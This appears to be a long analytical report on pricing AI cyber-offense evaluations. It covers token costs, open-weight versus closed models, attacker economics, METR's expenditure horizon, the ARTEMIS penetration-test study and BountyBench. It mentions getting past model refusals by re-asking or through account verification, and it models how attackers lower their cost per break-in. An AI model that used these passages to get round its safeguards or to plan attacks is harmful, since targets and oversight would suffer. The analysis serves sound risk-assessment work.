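Zhang, Park and colleagues found that an ordinary fuzzer with no language model could trigger 34 of the 63 planted flaws. This took 8,906 hours of processor time. At an assumed five cents an hour, that would cost about $445, or $13 per flaw. This is another partial result, because the researchers ran the fuzzer only on the entry points they knew led to a flaw. A real search would have had to try all 301.

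The fuzzer triggered 30 of 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of 23 in Java programs. Many of the Java flaws needed an input in a complicated format, which random changes rarely produce, and extra attempts are worth paying for only if each has some chance of working. The competing systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, probably mostly because of their language models.

Automatic checks can also reject real flaws. One planted flaw caused a crash only the second time the program ran, so systems that tested each input once threw away valid proofs. Another required a different error detector from the usual one, and only one team used it.

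A crash proves only that the program misbehaves. Anthropic's scanner gave curl's maintainers a way to reproduce each of its 45 findings, but they still had to decide which findings could harm anyone.

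## Comparing costs between models and between dates

A cost comparison can show which of two models is better value, or how quickly a capability is getting cheaper. Either way, the two sets of runs should differ only in what the evaluator wants to compare. This is hard because a new model often comes with new prices and new rules about what it will refuse.

### What has to match

Costs can be compared only if they cover the same tasks, including any that a model failed or skipped. OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at 5% of the cost. But Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) mentions that Fable's results exclude nine tasks on which a fallback model took over. Excluding nine tasks probably can't explain a twentyfold difference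 in cost, but it means the two results cover slightly different sets of tasks.

Comparing two models' costs also requires the same scaffold, range of budgets and definition of success for both. Lu and Chen found that changing the scaffold could alter one model's cost nearly sixfold. A low budget limit can make a model look cheap by cutting off its most expensive successes. The definition of success matters because getting halfway through a cyber range costs less than finishing it.

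Finally, reports need to date their prices, because the price of the same model can change. On August 2, 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, according to CostPerPrompt's *Live AI API Pricing & LLM Cost Calculators*. By September 4, the prices were $4 and $20, according to *GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Sol* (Popular AI, 2026). A run with a million tokens of new input and 100,000 tokens of output would have cost $8 at the August prices and $6 at the September prices.

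Which date's prices to use depends on the question. Someone choosing between two models should price both at today's rates, but measuring how fast a capability has become cheaper means pricing each model at the rates customers paid at the time.

### Tokens and dollars

Publishing token counts lets readers recalculate a cost when prices change. But token counts can't replace dollar costs, because a token from a large model usually takes more computing power than one from a small model. Models also split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

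Token counts alone can be a misleading guide to cost. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, a page of results from an independent testing company, reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote 42 million output tokens on a set of nine evaluations, compared with a median of 62 million for comparable models. However, Astra's output price was $50 per million tokens, and the median price was $10. Its output therefore cost $2,100, while 62 million tokens at the median price would cost $620. The whole evaluation of Astra cost $3,013.

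The same problem affects Irregular's comparison of successful runs by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, which assumed equal token prices. At the September prices, Astra cost 2.5 times as much as Sol for every kind of token. If the mix of tokens was similar, Astra's successful runs were cheaper only if they used less than 40% as many tokens as Sol's. At Sol's August prices, that threshold would have been about 50% to 60%.

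### Discounts, surcharges and rented hardware

A model can also have several prices on the same day. *GPT-6.2 Astra*, from the software directory TrustList, lists a batch service at half the standard price, a fast mode at double and an "Ultrafast" mode at triple. Customers get 30% off if they can wait up to two hours for a reply, and 40% off if they can wait up to eight.

These discounts are less useful for agents than they look, because an agent needs each reply before taking its next step. If every reply took two hours, a 200-turn run would last almost 17 days. The standard price is probably the best basis for comparing agents, unless the evaluator used another service.

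Requests with more than 272,000 input tokens also carry a surcharge, which doubles the price of all their input and raises the price of all their output by 50%. Re-reading 270,000 cached tokens costs about 11 cents, but re-reading 280,000 costs about 22 cents. Two scaffolds could use the same total number of tokens and get quite different bills because one compacts the conversation sooner.

Someone who runs an open-weight model on rented hardware pays by the hour instead. The cost of each run is then roughly

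hourly rent × hours ÷ number of runs sharing the machine

If a machine rents for $20 an hour, a 15-hour run would cost $300 on its own, or $15 per run if 20 runs could share the machine without slowing down. CostPerPrompt found that the rental price of the same chip varied fivefold across ten providers. The cost of a self-hosted run is therefore hard to interpret unless the report also gives the hardware, the rent and the number of runs that shared the machine.

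### A fixed score and the best score

Suppose the best model this year scores 50% on a test for $10. Next year, a small model scores 50% for $1, while the new best model scores 80% for $15. The cost of a 50% score has fallen tenfold, but the cost of the best available score has risen by half. People who say AI is getting cheaper usually mean that the cost of a given score is falling, while complaints about the cost of evaluations are usually about the rising cost of the best score.

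Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured both. They collected archived token prices from April 2024 to October 2025 and used the cheapest available provider for each model. They then multiplied those prices by the number of tokens the models had used on three benchmarks, which covered science questions, mathematics and software engineering. To estimate the trend at a fixed score, they fitted

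log(cost) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × logit(score) + *β*₂ × time

The logit of a score *s* is ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The coefficient *β*₂ measures how the cost changes over time for models with the same score. With natural logarithms and time in years, the cost falls by a factor of *e*^(−*β*₂) each year.

The main estimate excludes any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost. In that estimate, the cost of a fixed score fell about five- to tenfold a year. With all the models included, the decline was slower by almost a factor of two.

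Rates varied widely around the average. On the science questions, the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The software benchmark had just 21 data points, too few to establish that the cost fell at all.

How fast costs appear to fall also depends on the test, even within one subject. Gundlach and colleagues cite trends in cost-of-pass, a measure that Erol and colleagues introduced. It fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, but only 3.23-fold a year on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition.

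All these rates are well below the top of an earlier range of 10- to 1,000-fold a year, which was based on token prices. Gundlach and colleagues think their estimate is lower partly because it counts the extra tokens that newer models use.

They also found that the cost of running the benchmarks had stayed flat or risen. Better models tended to be larger and to reason for longer, which cancelled out the savings. Some models cost thousands of dollars to test on the software benchmark.

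None of the three benchmarks behind this rate covers cybersecurity, so using it to predict the price of an attack is a guess. A trend in the price of reaching a fixed score also can't start until some model reaches that score. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, so there is no earlier price to compare with GPT-6 Astra's $429.

### From $429 to $168

The costs of the two Astra models are unusually easy to compare because both models succeeded in every completed run on the same range with their safeguards off, with no failures to account for. The median cost fell by 61%, from $429 to $168. The next step is to determine how much of that drop came from lower prices.

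| Price per million tokens | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | $10 | $8 | −20% |
| Cached input | $1 | $0.40 | −60% |
| Output | $50 | $40 | −20% |

If every price had fallen by 20%, the same tokens would have cost about $343, and the remaining halving would have come from using fewer or cheaper tokens. But cached input fell by 60%, and agents use a lot of it. If a share *w* of GPT-6 Astra's bill was for cached input, the same tokens at the new prices would cost

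$429 × (0.8 × (1 − *w*) + 0.4 × *w*) = $429 × (0.8 − 0.4*w*)

| Cached input's share of the old bill | Same tokens at new prices | Further fall needed to reach $168 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $343 | 51% |
| 25% | $300 | 44% |
| 50% | $257 | 35% |
| 75% | $215 | 22% |
| 100% | $172 | 2% |

The hypothetical 40-turn run used earlier to explain caching gives a rough idea of the share. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, cached input would make up 48% of its cost, rising to 64% if the run lasted 80 turns. Runs on Zero Energy took many hours, so 50% to 75% seems plausible. In that case, lower prices explain between two-thirds and four-fifths of the saving. (This ignores charges for cache writes, which could change the split a little.)

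Other tests provide good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra also uses fewer tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says both new models get better results with fewer output tokens. According to Newsroom America, GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost. Lower prices can't explain all of that saving, because they would have cut the cost only to 40% of GPT-6 Astra's even if the entire bill had been for cached input.

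How much of the 61% cost reduction on Zero Energy came from lower prices, and how much from token use, depends on which prices AISI used, which is unconfirmed. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in the week before OpenAI launched it on November 17. If AISI applied GPT-6 Astra's prices to both models, the whole reduction came from using fewer or cheaper tokens, and customers today would pay between $67 and $134 for the same tokens rather than $168.

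The running times are weak evidence that this happened. Dividing Constantin's median costs by the median times gives $10.07 an hour for GPT-6 Astra and $10.91 for GPT-6.2 Astra. If the newer model's cost was calculated at the lower prices, it must have used at least 35% more tokens per hour than GPT-6 Astra, assuming a similar mix of tokens. That could easily be true, since models and servers differ in speed.

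This comparison covers only two models, which is too few to establish a trend. They came out about two and a half months apart, and extrapolating the fall from $429 to $168 over that time would give a roughly 90-fold drop per year.

### Open-weight and closed models

AISI's July 2026 comparison of open-weight and closed models measured the gap between them in months. On 70 narrow cyber tasks, with five attempts at each and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

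AISI therefore estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It considers the cyber range results weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks.

The cost figures show how much the open-weight models saved:

| Models compared | What the cost covers | Closed model | Open-weight model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | One narrow task | $15.17 | $6.12 | 2.5 |
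| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | 100 million tokens on a range | $85 | $46 | 1.8 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | One narrow task | $12.50 | $0.28 | 45 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 100 million tokens on a range | $85 | $1.19 | 71 |

The range costs all cover the same number of tokens, so the cost ratios between models mostly reflect prices. On the tasks, the ratios also depend on how many tokens each model used. DeepSeek's cost advantage is smaller on the tasks than on the ranges, which suggests that it used about 60% more tokens than Opus 4.5. GLM-5.2's advantage is larger on the tasks, which suggests that it used about a quarter fewer tokens than Opus 4.6. These estimates are rough because the mix of cached and new tokens may have differed.

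The task costs cover only tasks that both models solved on every attempt. This is a fair way to compare prices for reliable work, but it leaves out harder tasks, where a cheap model might need many attempts.

The costs per task are also oddly high. At the 85 cents per million tokens that the Opus models cost on the ranges, a full 2.5-million-token attempt would cost about $2, and five attempts about $11. The $15.17 figure may come from runs with less caching, or from AISI's separate tests with 50 million tokens per task. AISI doesn't say which runs the figure covers.

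The costs for open-weight models are based on the prices their developers advertise. AISI ran these models through other providers, so the costs aren't what it paid, either.

In October 2026, Epoch AI made a similar estimate using its own index of cyber benchmarks. Its *Open-weight models* found that the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests and models, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened since July. But the gap seems larger in cybersecurity than in general. On its broader index of AI capabilities, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May.

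### Matching an older score

A lag in months is the age of the closed model that an open-weight model has caught up with. It doesn't measure how far ahead the best closed model is now. By the time GLM-5.2 came out in June, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had recorded. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

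On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 of 32 and then stalled. The $46 is the cost of that incomplete attempt. The results give no evidence that GLM-5.2 would finish the range for $460, and it quite possibly wouldn't finish on any budget.

The choice of tasks can also make two models look equal when they aren't. GPT-5.6 Sol's token prices are 40% of GPT-6 Astra's. On Irregular's short challenges in evading detection, Sol scored 51% and Astra 52%, but on FrontierCyber, Sol solved 34 challenges and Astra solved 86. A claim that Sol matches Astra for less money would be reasonable for the evasion challenges but wrong for FrontierCyber.

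When a cheap model matches an expensive one, it is worth checking whether the test was hard enough to reveal a difference in capability. If both models solve nearly every task, the results can show which is cheaper for those tasks, but not that they are equally capable.

### Refusals and account status

Refusals especially complicate comparisons between open-weight and closed models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in a test by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. A closed model might refuse most of the same tasks on an ordinary account.

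An ordinary account is suitable for measuring what a member of the public could get for their money, but not for measuring what the model can do. Evaluators make a mistake when they compare one model's public version with another model's unrestricted version and attribute the difference to ability.

Even the same model can change enormously. Kassianik and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models before and after their account passed the first tier of OpenAI's verification in July 2026:

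| Model | Cybench, before | Cybench, after | Log investigations, before | Log investigations, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 85.5% | 92.1% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 72.6% | 83.7% | 71.2% |

Sol's jump on Cybench seems to be due to verification, since it had refused 106 of its 117 earlier runs and solved the puzzle in the other 11. But verification can't easily explain the other changes. All three models scored 12 to 14 points lower on the log investigations afterwards, although none had refused any of them before, and Luna also did worse on Cybench.

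Something else probably changed between the two sets of runs, or the scores vary a lot by chance. Kassianik and colleagues say the date and OpenAI's servers could have contributed, and don't attribute the whole difference to verification. If the unknown change also made the models worse at Cybench, verification might have helped Sol more than the scores show. Testing a verified and an unverified account on the same day, with the same tasks, would resolve most of this uncertainty.

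The change in refusals would also affect Sol's cost per success. Before verification, its 11 successes cost about 14 cents each because the refused runs cost almost nothing. Afterwards, it solved about 102 of 117. If those runs cost as much on average as GPT-5.5's, which had the same list price in early August, each success would cost about 42 cents. Sol would then look three times as expensive, even though it succeeded far more often.

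## Relating evaluation cost to what attackers and defenders would pay

The cost of an evaluation differs from the cost of an attack, because attackers have expenses that the evaluation leaves out and can save money in ways that evaluators usually don't try. Defenders who use the same models pay a different amount from either.

### What changes outside the test

Active defenders make attacks more expensive. They lower the chance that a run succeeds, and after a failed attempt they may close the route it used, so the attacker has to find another. Zero Energy had no security team watching, so its $168 median doesn't include these added costs.

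Attackers also need a model that will help them. Getting around a public version's refusals takes time, and the developer may close the account partway through an attack. An open-weight model avoids these problems but may be less capable. Attackers have to pay for servers and for connections that hide their identity, and they need to know how to set everything up. Irregular points out that an unskilled attacker who can't reproduce the evaluator's setup will pay more for each success.

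Other differences make attacks cheaper. An attacker may have a better scaffold than the evaluator, and can reuse tools built for one attack in the next. Prices also fall. Irregular gives the example of a challenge that costs $500 to solve today and might cost $50 in a year.

Many attackers can also choose the weakest target, while evaluators attack the targets they have built. Suppose a run costs $10 and succeeds 20% of the time against 10 badly protected companies and 0.1% of the time against 90 others. Attacking these companies at random would cost an average of about $480 per success, but an attacker who could pick out the weak ones would pay $50 per success.

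Together, these differences can move the cost a long way in either direction. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| | Evaluation | Attack with added obstacles | Same attack, better organized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model use per run | $40 | $40 | $10 |
| Servers and accounts per run | $0 | $20 | $20 |
| Attacker's time per run | $0 | $25 | $25 |
| Success rate | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Cost per success | $200 | $850 | $183 |

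The evaluation's $200 is close to the final figure only by coincidence. In the last column, the model accounts for less than a fifth of the cost, so even a free model would only lower the cost per success from $183 to $150. Falling token prices matter less when other expenses make up most of the cost.

A company that uses a model to test its own network avoids some of these expenses. It doesn't have to hide, and it can ask the developer for an account with fewer restrictions. But it has to check the model's reports and repair every serious flaw, while an attacker may need only one.

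### When cost per success tracks risk

Irregular argues that the expected cost per success is a good guide to risk when attackers have limited money and don't care much which target they hit. These attackers can try many systems at once and retry the ones they fail to breach. They also face few consequences for failing, because it is hard to prove who was responsible. Defenders have to distinguish real threats from failed attacks and ordinary traffic, and thorough monitoring can cost more than attacking.

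In these conditions, money is one of the main barriers. Irregular is mostly concerned about attackers who previously couldn't carry out complex attacks on a large scale but could afford even $1,000 per success.

The usual formula no longer works if failures have a cost of their own. Suppose each run costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure costs the attacker a further *L*, perhaps for new accounts and servers. The cost per success is then

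(*c* + (1 − *p*)*L*)/*p*

If *L* is zero, this is the usual *c*/*p*. A larger *L* can reverse the ranking of two models, as in this invented example:

| | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per run | $5 | $400 |
| Success rate | 5% | 80% |
| Cost per success if failures are free | $100 | $500 |
| Cost per success if each failure costs $100 | $2,000 | $525 |
| Chance of success within three tries | 14% | 99% |

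An attacker with $5,000, thousands of possible targets and no cost for failing would choose the cheap model. The money would pay for 1,000 runs and about 50 break-ins, compared with about 10 break-ins using the expensive model. But if each failure cost the attacker $100, the cheap model would cost nearly four times as much per break-in as the expensive one.

The chance of success within three tries matters most to a state group attacking one well-defended system, because a failure can alert the defenders and have political consequences. The group could easily afford $500, and probably $50,000, so the cheap model's price doesn't help if three failures would end the operation.

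For this kind of attacker, a small improvement in an already high success rate can be valuable. METR suggests measuring reliability as −log₁₀(1 − *p*), which rises by 1 each time the failure rate falls tenfold. On this scale, going from 90% to 99% counts as much as going from 99% to 99.9%. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs on Zero Energy would probably matter more to a state group than the $168, although a security team could have lowered that success rate considerably.

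Evaluators rarely know which kind of attacker will use a model. Publishing the success rate for a single try next to the cost per success would help, since an attack can have a low cost per success even if it almost always fails.

### Comparing an agent with a person

An AI agent that can carry out an attack for $200 adds little to the danger if a person could already do it for $100. METR describes several ways to compare the two costs, all based on one curve showing the score an agent reaches for each amount of spending, *s*<sub>A</sub>(*x*), and another showing the score a person reaches for the same amount, *s*<sub>H</sub>(*x*).

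The human-relative cost is the cost of having a person reach a given score, divided by the cost of having the agent reach it. A value of 4 means the agent costs a quarter as much. The expenditure horizon is the highest budget at which the agent does at least as well as a person with the same budget.

Suppose a person and an agent are both looking for flaws in a program. The person finds one flaw for every $1,000, so the human curve is a straight line. The agent finds √(*x*/250) flaws for *x* dollars, so its curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. The two curves cross at $4,000, where each has found four flaws.

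| Flaws found | Agent's cost | Person's cost | Human-relative cost | Saving from using the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $250 | $1,000 | 4 | $750 |
| 2 | $1,000 | $2,000 | 2 | $1,000 |
| 3 | $2,250 | $3,000 | 1.3 | $750 |
| 4 | $4,000 | $4,000 | 1 | $0 |
| 5 | $6,250 | $5,000 | 0.8 | −$1,250 |

The expenditure horizon is $4,000, but that doesn't make $4,000 a sensible amount to spend on the agent. Its third flaw costs an extra $1,250, and a person would find another for $1,000. It would be cheaper to switch to the person after two flaws, when the saving is largest. (This assumes that the person can still find a flaw for every $1,000 after the agent has taken the easy ones, which may be optimistic.)

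Suppose the agent keeps finding a flaw for every $250 without slowing down. It is ahead at every budget, so the curves never cross and there is no finite expenditure horizon. The largest possible saving is also unbounded, because each flaw saves another $750. The human-relative cost is still 4 at every score, so it is the most useful of these measures once agents are better at every level.

METR (2026) applied the expenditure horizon to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people needed about $2,500 of labor to cut the training time by 1%, based on interviews with two leading contributors and a language model's estimates of the work behind each record. It then let six models work alone on the same problem, each with a budget of up to $10,000.

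Claude Opus 4.8 had a horizon of $3,300 and GPT-5.5 $2,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their horizons were zero. Compute for experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and a cost estimate based only on tokens would have omitted it.

The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If people needed only $1,000 per 1%, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would be $14,400. METR considers its estimate of that cost very uncertain and probably too low, because the time people spend thinking about ideas or reading other people's research is hard to count. The ranking of the two models is also uncertain, since GPT-5.5 came out slightly ahead under the lowest assumed cost.

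These results are for a programming contest, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that they leave out newer models such as Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. The measure may also be harder to apply to break-ins. METR recommends it for problems with fairly steady progress, but an attacker might get nowhere for hours and then suddenly get in.

The human-relative cost is easier to estimate for a cyber range, because the target can be a finished attack. AISI thinks an expert would need about 20 hours to finish The Last Ones, which would cost $2,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. A model that finished it at an expected cost of $500 would have a human-relative cost of 4, if the expert were certain to succeed.

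### Agents and professional testers on a real network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) compared agents with ten professionals who attack systems, with permission, to find security flaws. The target was a university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers scored each valid finding for its severity and technical difficulty.

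They also built a scaffold called ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model sends other models to investigate possible flaws, and a separate stage checks their findings. One version used only GPT-5. The other used models from several companies as supervisors and Claude Sonnet 4 for everything else.

| | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | ARTEMIS with mixed models | Ten professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals it outscored | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | – |
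| Valid findings | 6 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 69 of 71 |
| Cost per hour | $18.21 | $59 | about $60 |

The version of ARTEMIS that beat nine of the ten professionals cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the $60 an hour for a professional. The paper's abstract gives this result alongside a cost of $18 an hour, which applies to "certain ARTEMIS variants" but not to this one.

The $60 is an average US salary of $125,034 divided by the hours in a working year, and it leaves out benefits and other costs of employing someone. The professionals in the study instead received a flat $2,000 each, which is $200 an hour if they worked the requested minimum of ten hours. At that rate, even the more expensive version of ARTEMIS cost less than a third as much per hour as a person.

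The agents' hourly costs cover only what the model providers charged, not the work of building ARTEMIS, the servers it ran on or the people who supervised it. A researcher watched the agents at all times and could stop them, and someone from the university's IT department monitored the network. If the researcher's time cost $40 an hour, the cheaper version would cost $58 an hour. An attacker wouldn't pay for that supervision, but a company testing its own live network probably would.

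At these rates, ten hours of work cost about $30 per valid finding for the GPT-5 version and $66 for the mixed version. The professionals cost $87 per valid finding at the salary rate, or $290 at their actual pay. Those averages count trivial and critical findings equally, and the agents and professionals didn't find the same things. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that both versions of ARTEMIS missed because they struggled with graphical interfaces. But both versions broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers wouldn't load its login page.

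Lin and colleagues ran each version only once, so luck could explain some of the difference between versions. The experiment is also a poor guide to the price of a real attack, because the IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked.

### Pricing flaws by their bounties

Evaluations can also compare cost with the value of the result. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) does this with bug bounties, the rewards organizations pay for reporting or repairing flaws. It includes 40 flaws from 25 open-source projects, with bounties from $10 to $30,485. Agents tried to find an unspecified flaw, exploit one they had been told about, or repair it, with up to three attempts at each task.

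These are the results for o3, an OpenAI model from early 2025, in the company's Codex scaffold:

| Task | Successes | Cost of all attempts | Cost per success | Total bounties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | 5 of 40 | $123 | $25 | $3,720 |
| Exploit | 19 of 40 | $34 | $1.77 | None assigned |
| Repair | 36 of 40 | $45 | $1.24 | $14,152 |

The costs are rough because Zhang and colleagues had only a total bill for Codex, which they divided between the tasks according to how other agents' costs were distributed. Even so, finding a flaw seems to have cost well over ten times as much as exploiting or repairing one that someone else had described.

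The bounties for finding flaws came to 30 times the model's cost. The difference isn't all profit, because a person would still have to write to the organization and answer its questions, and a repair would have to satisfy the project's reviewers.

The paper's totals for all eight agents, $9,700 for finding flaws and $69,508 for repairing them, count a bounty once for each agent that earned it. Counting each bounty only once gives $5,825 for finding flaws and $14,794 for repairing them. No agent earned more than $3,720 for finding flaws, so none found the flaw with the $30,485 bounty.

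A bounty is a poor measure of harm because it is only what an organization chose to pay for a report or a repair. A rich company can offer more than a volunteer project whose software has far more users. The prices for three of the flaws also follow a fixed rule, under which the program gave 80% of the money to the person who reported the flaw and 20% to the project for fixing it, whatever the work involved.

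Zhang and colleagues put no price on exploiting a flaw and acknowledge that their totals leave out the harm attacks could cause. Bounties could even fall as the risk rises. If AI makes a type of flaw easy to find, organizations may pay less for reports of it, although an attack would do as much damage as before.

An attacker's potential earnings are a better guide to whether an attack is worth attempting. The smart-contract study could measure these earnings directly because its simulated attacks took money. But an attacker may earn far less than the harm the attack causes. A criminal who demands $50,000 to restore a hospital's computers might cause millions of dollars in losses and delay urgent treatment.

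### Cost in OpenAI's safety thresholds

Some developers' safety frameworks define which capabilities call for stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. The Critical definition for cybersecurity, restated in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), does not mention cost.

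OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, comes closer to addressing cost. Its description of cyber risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". The middle of its three cyber tiers covers models that help small organizations attack on a larger scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets.

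Price is surely one of those barriers, since a small organization could repeat a $500 operation many times but might not be able to afford a $500,000 one even once. However, the framework sets no limit on what an attack may cost. Its $1 billion figure refers to the damage from a single incident.

Leaving cost out makes sense for the top tier, which covers attacks that a state might pay almost anything to carry out. A price range would make the middle tier's definition clearer, because that tier depends partly on what small organizations can do. OpenAI may have a chance to add a price range to its other framework, the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it.

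Irregular suggests basing evaluation limits on what the relevant attackers can spend, with a margin in case they are more efficient than the evaluators. Suppose a developer wanted to rule out attacks that cost $1,000 or less and thought attackers might be five times as efficient. It would have to show in its own tests that a success costs more than $5,000. That would take about $15,000 of runs per task, even if every run failed.
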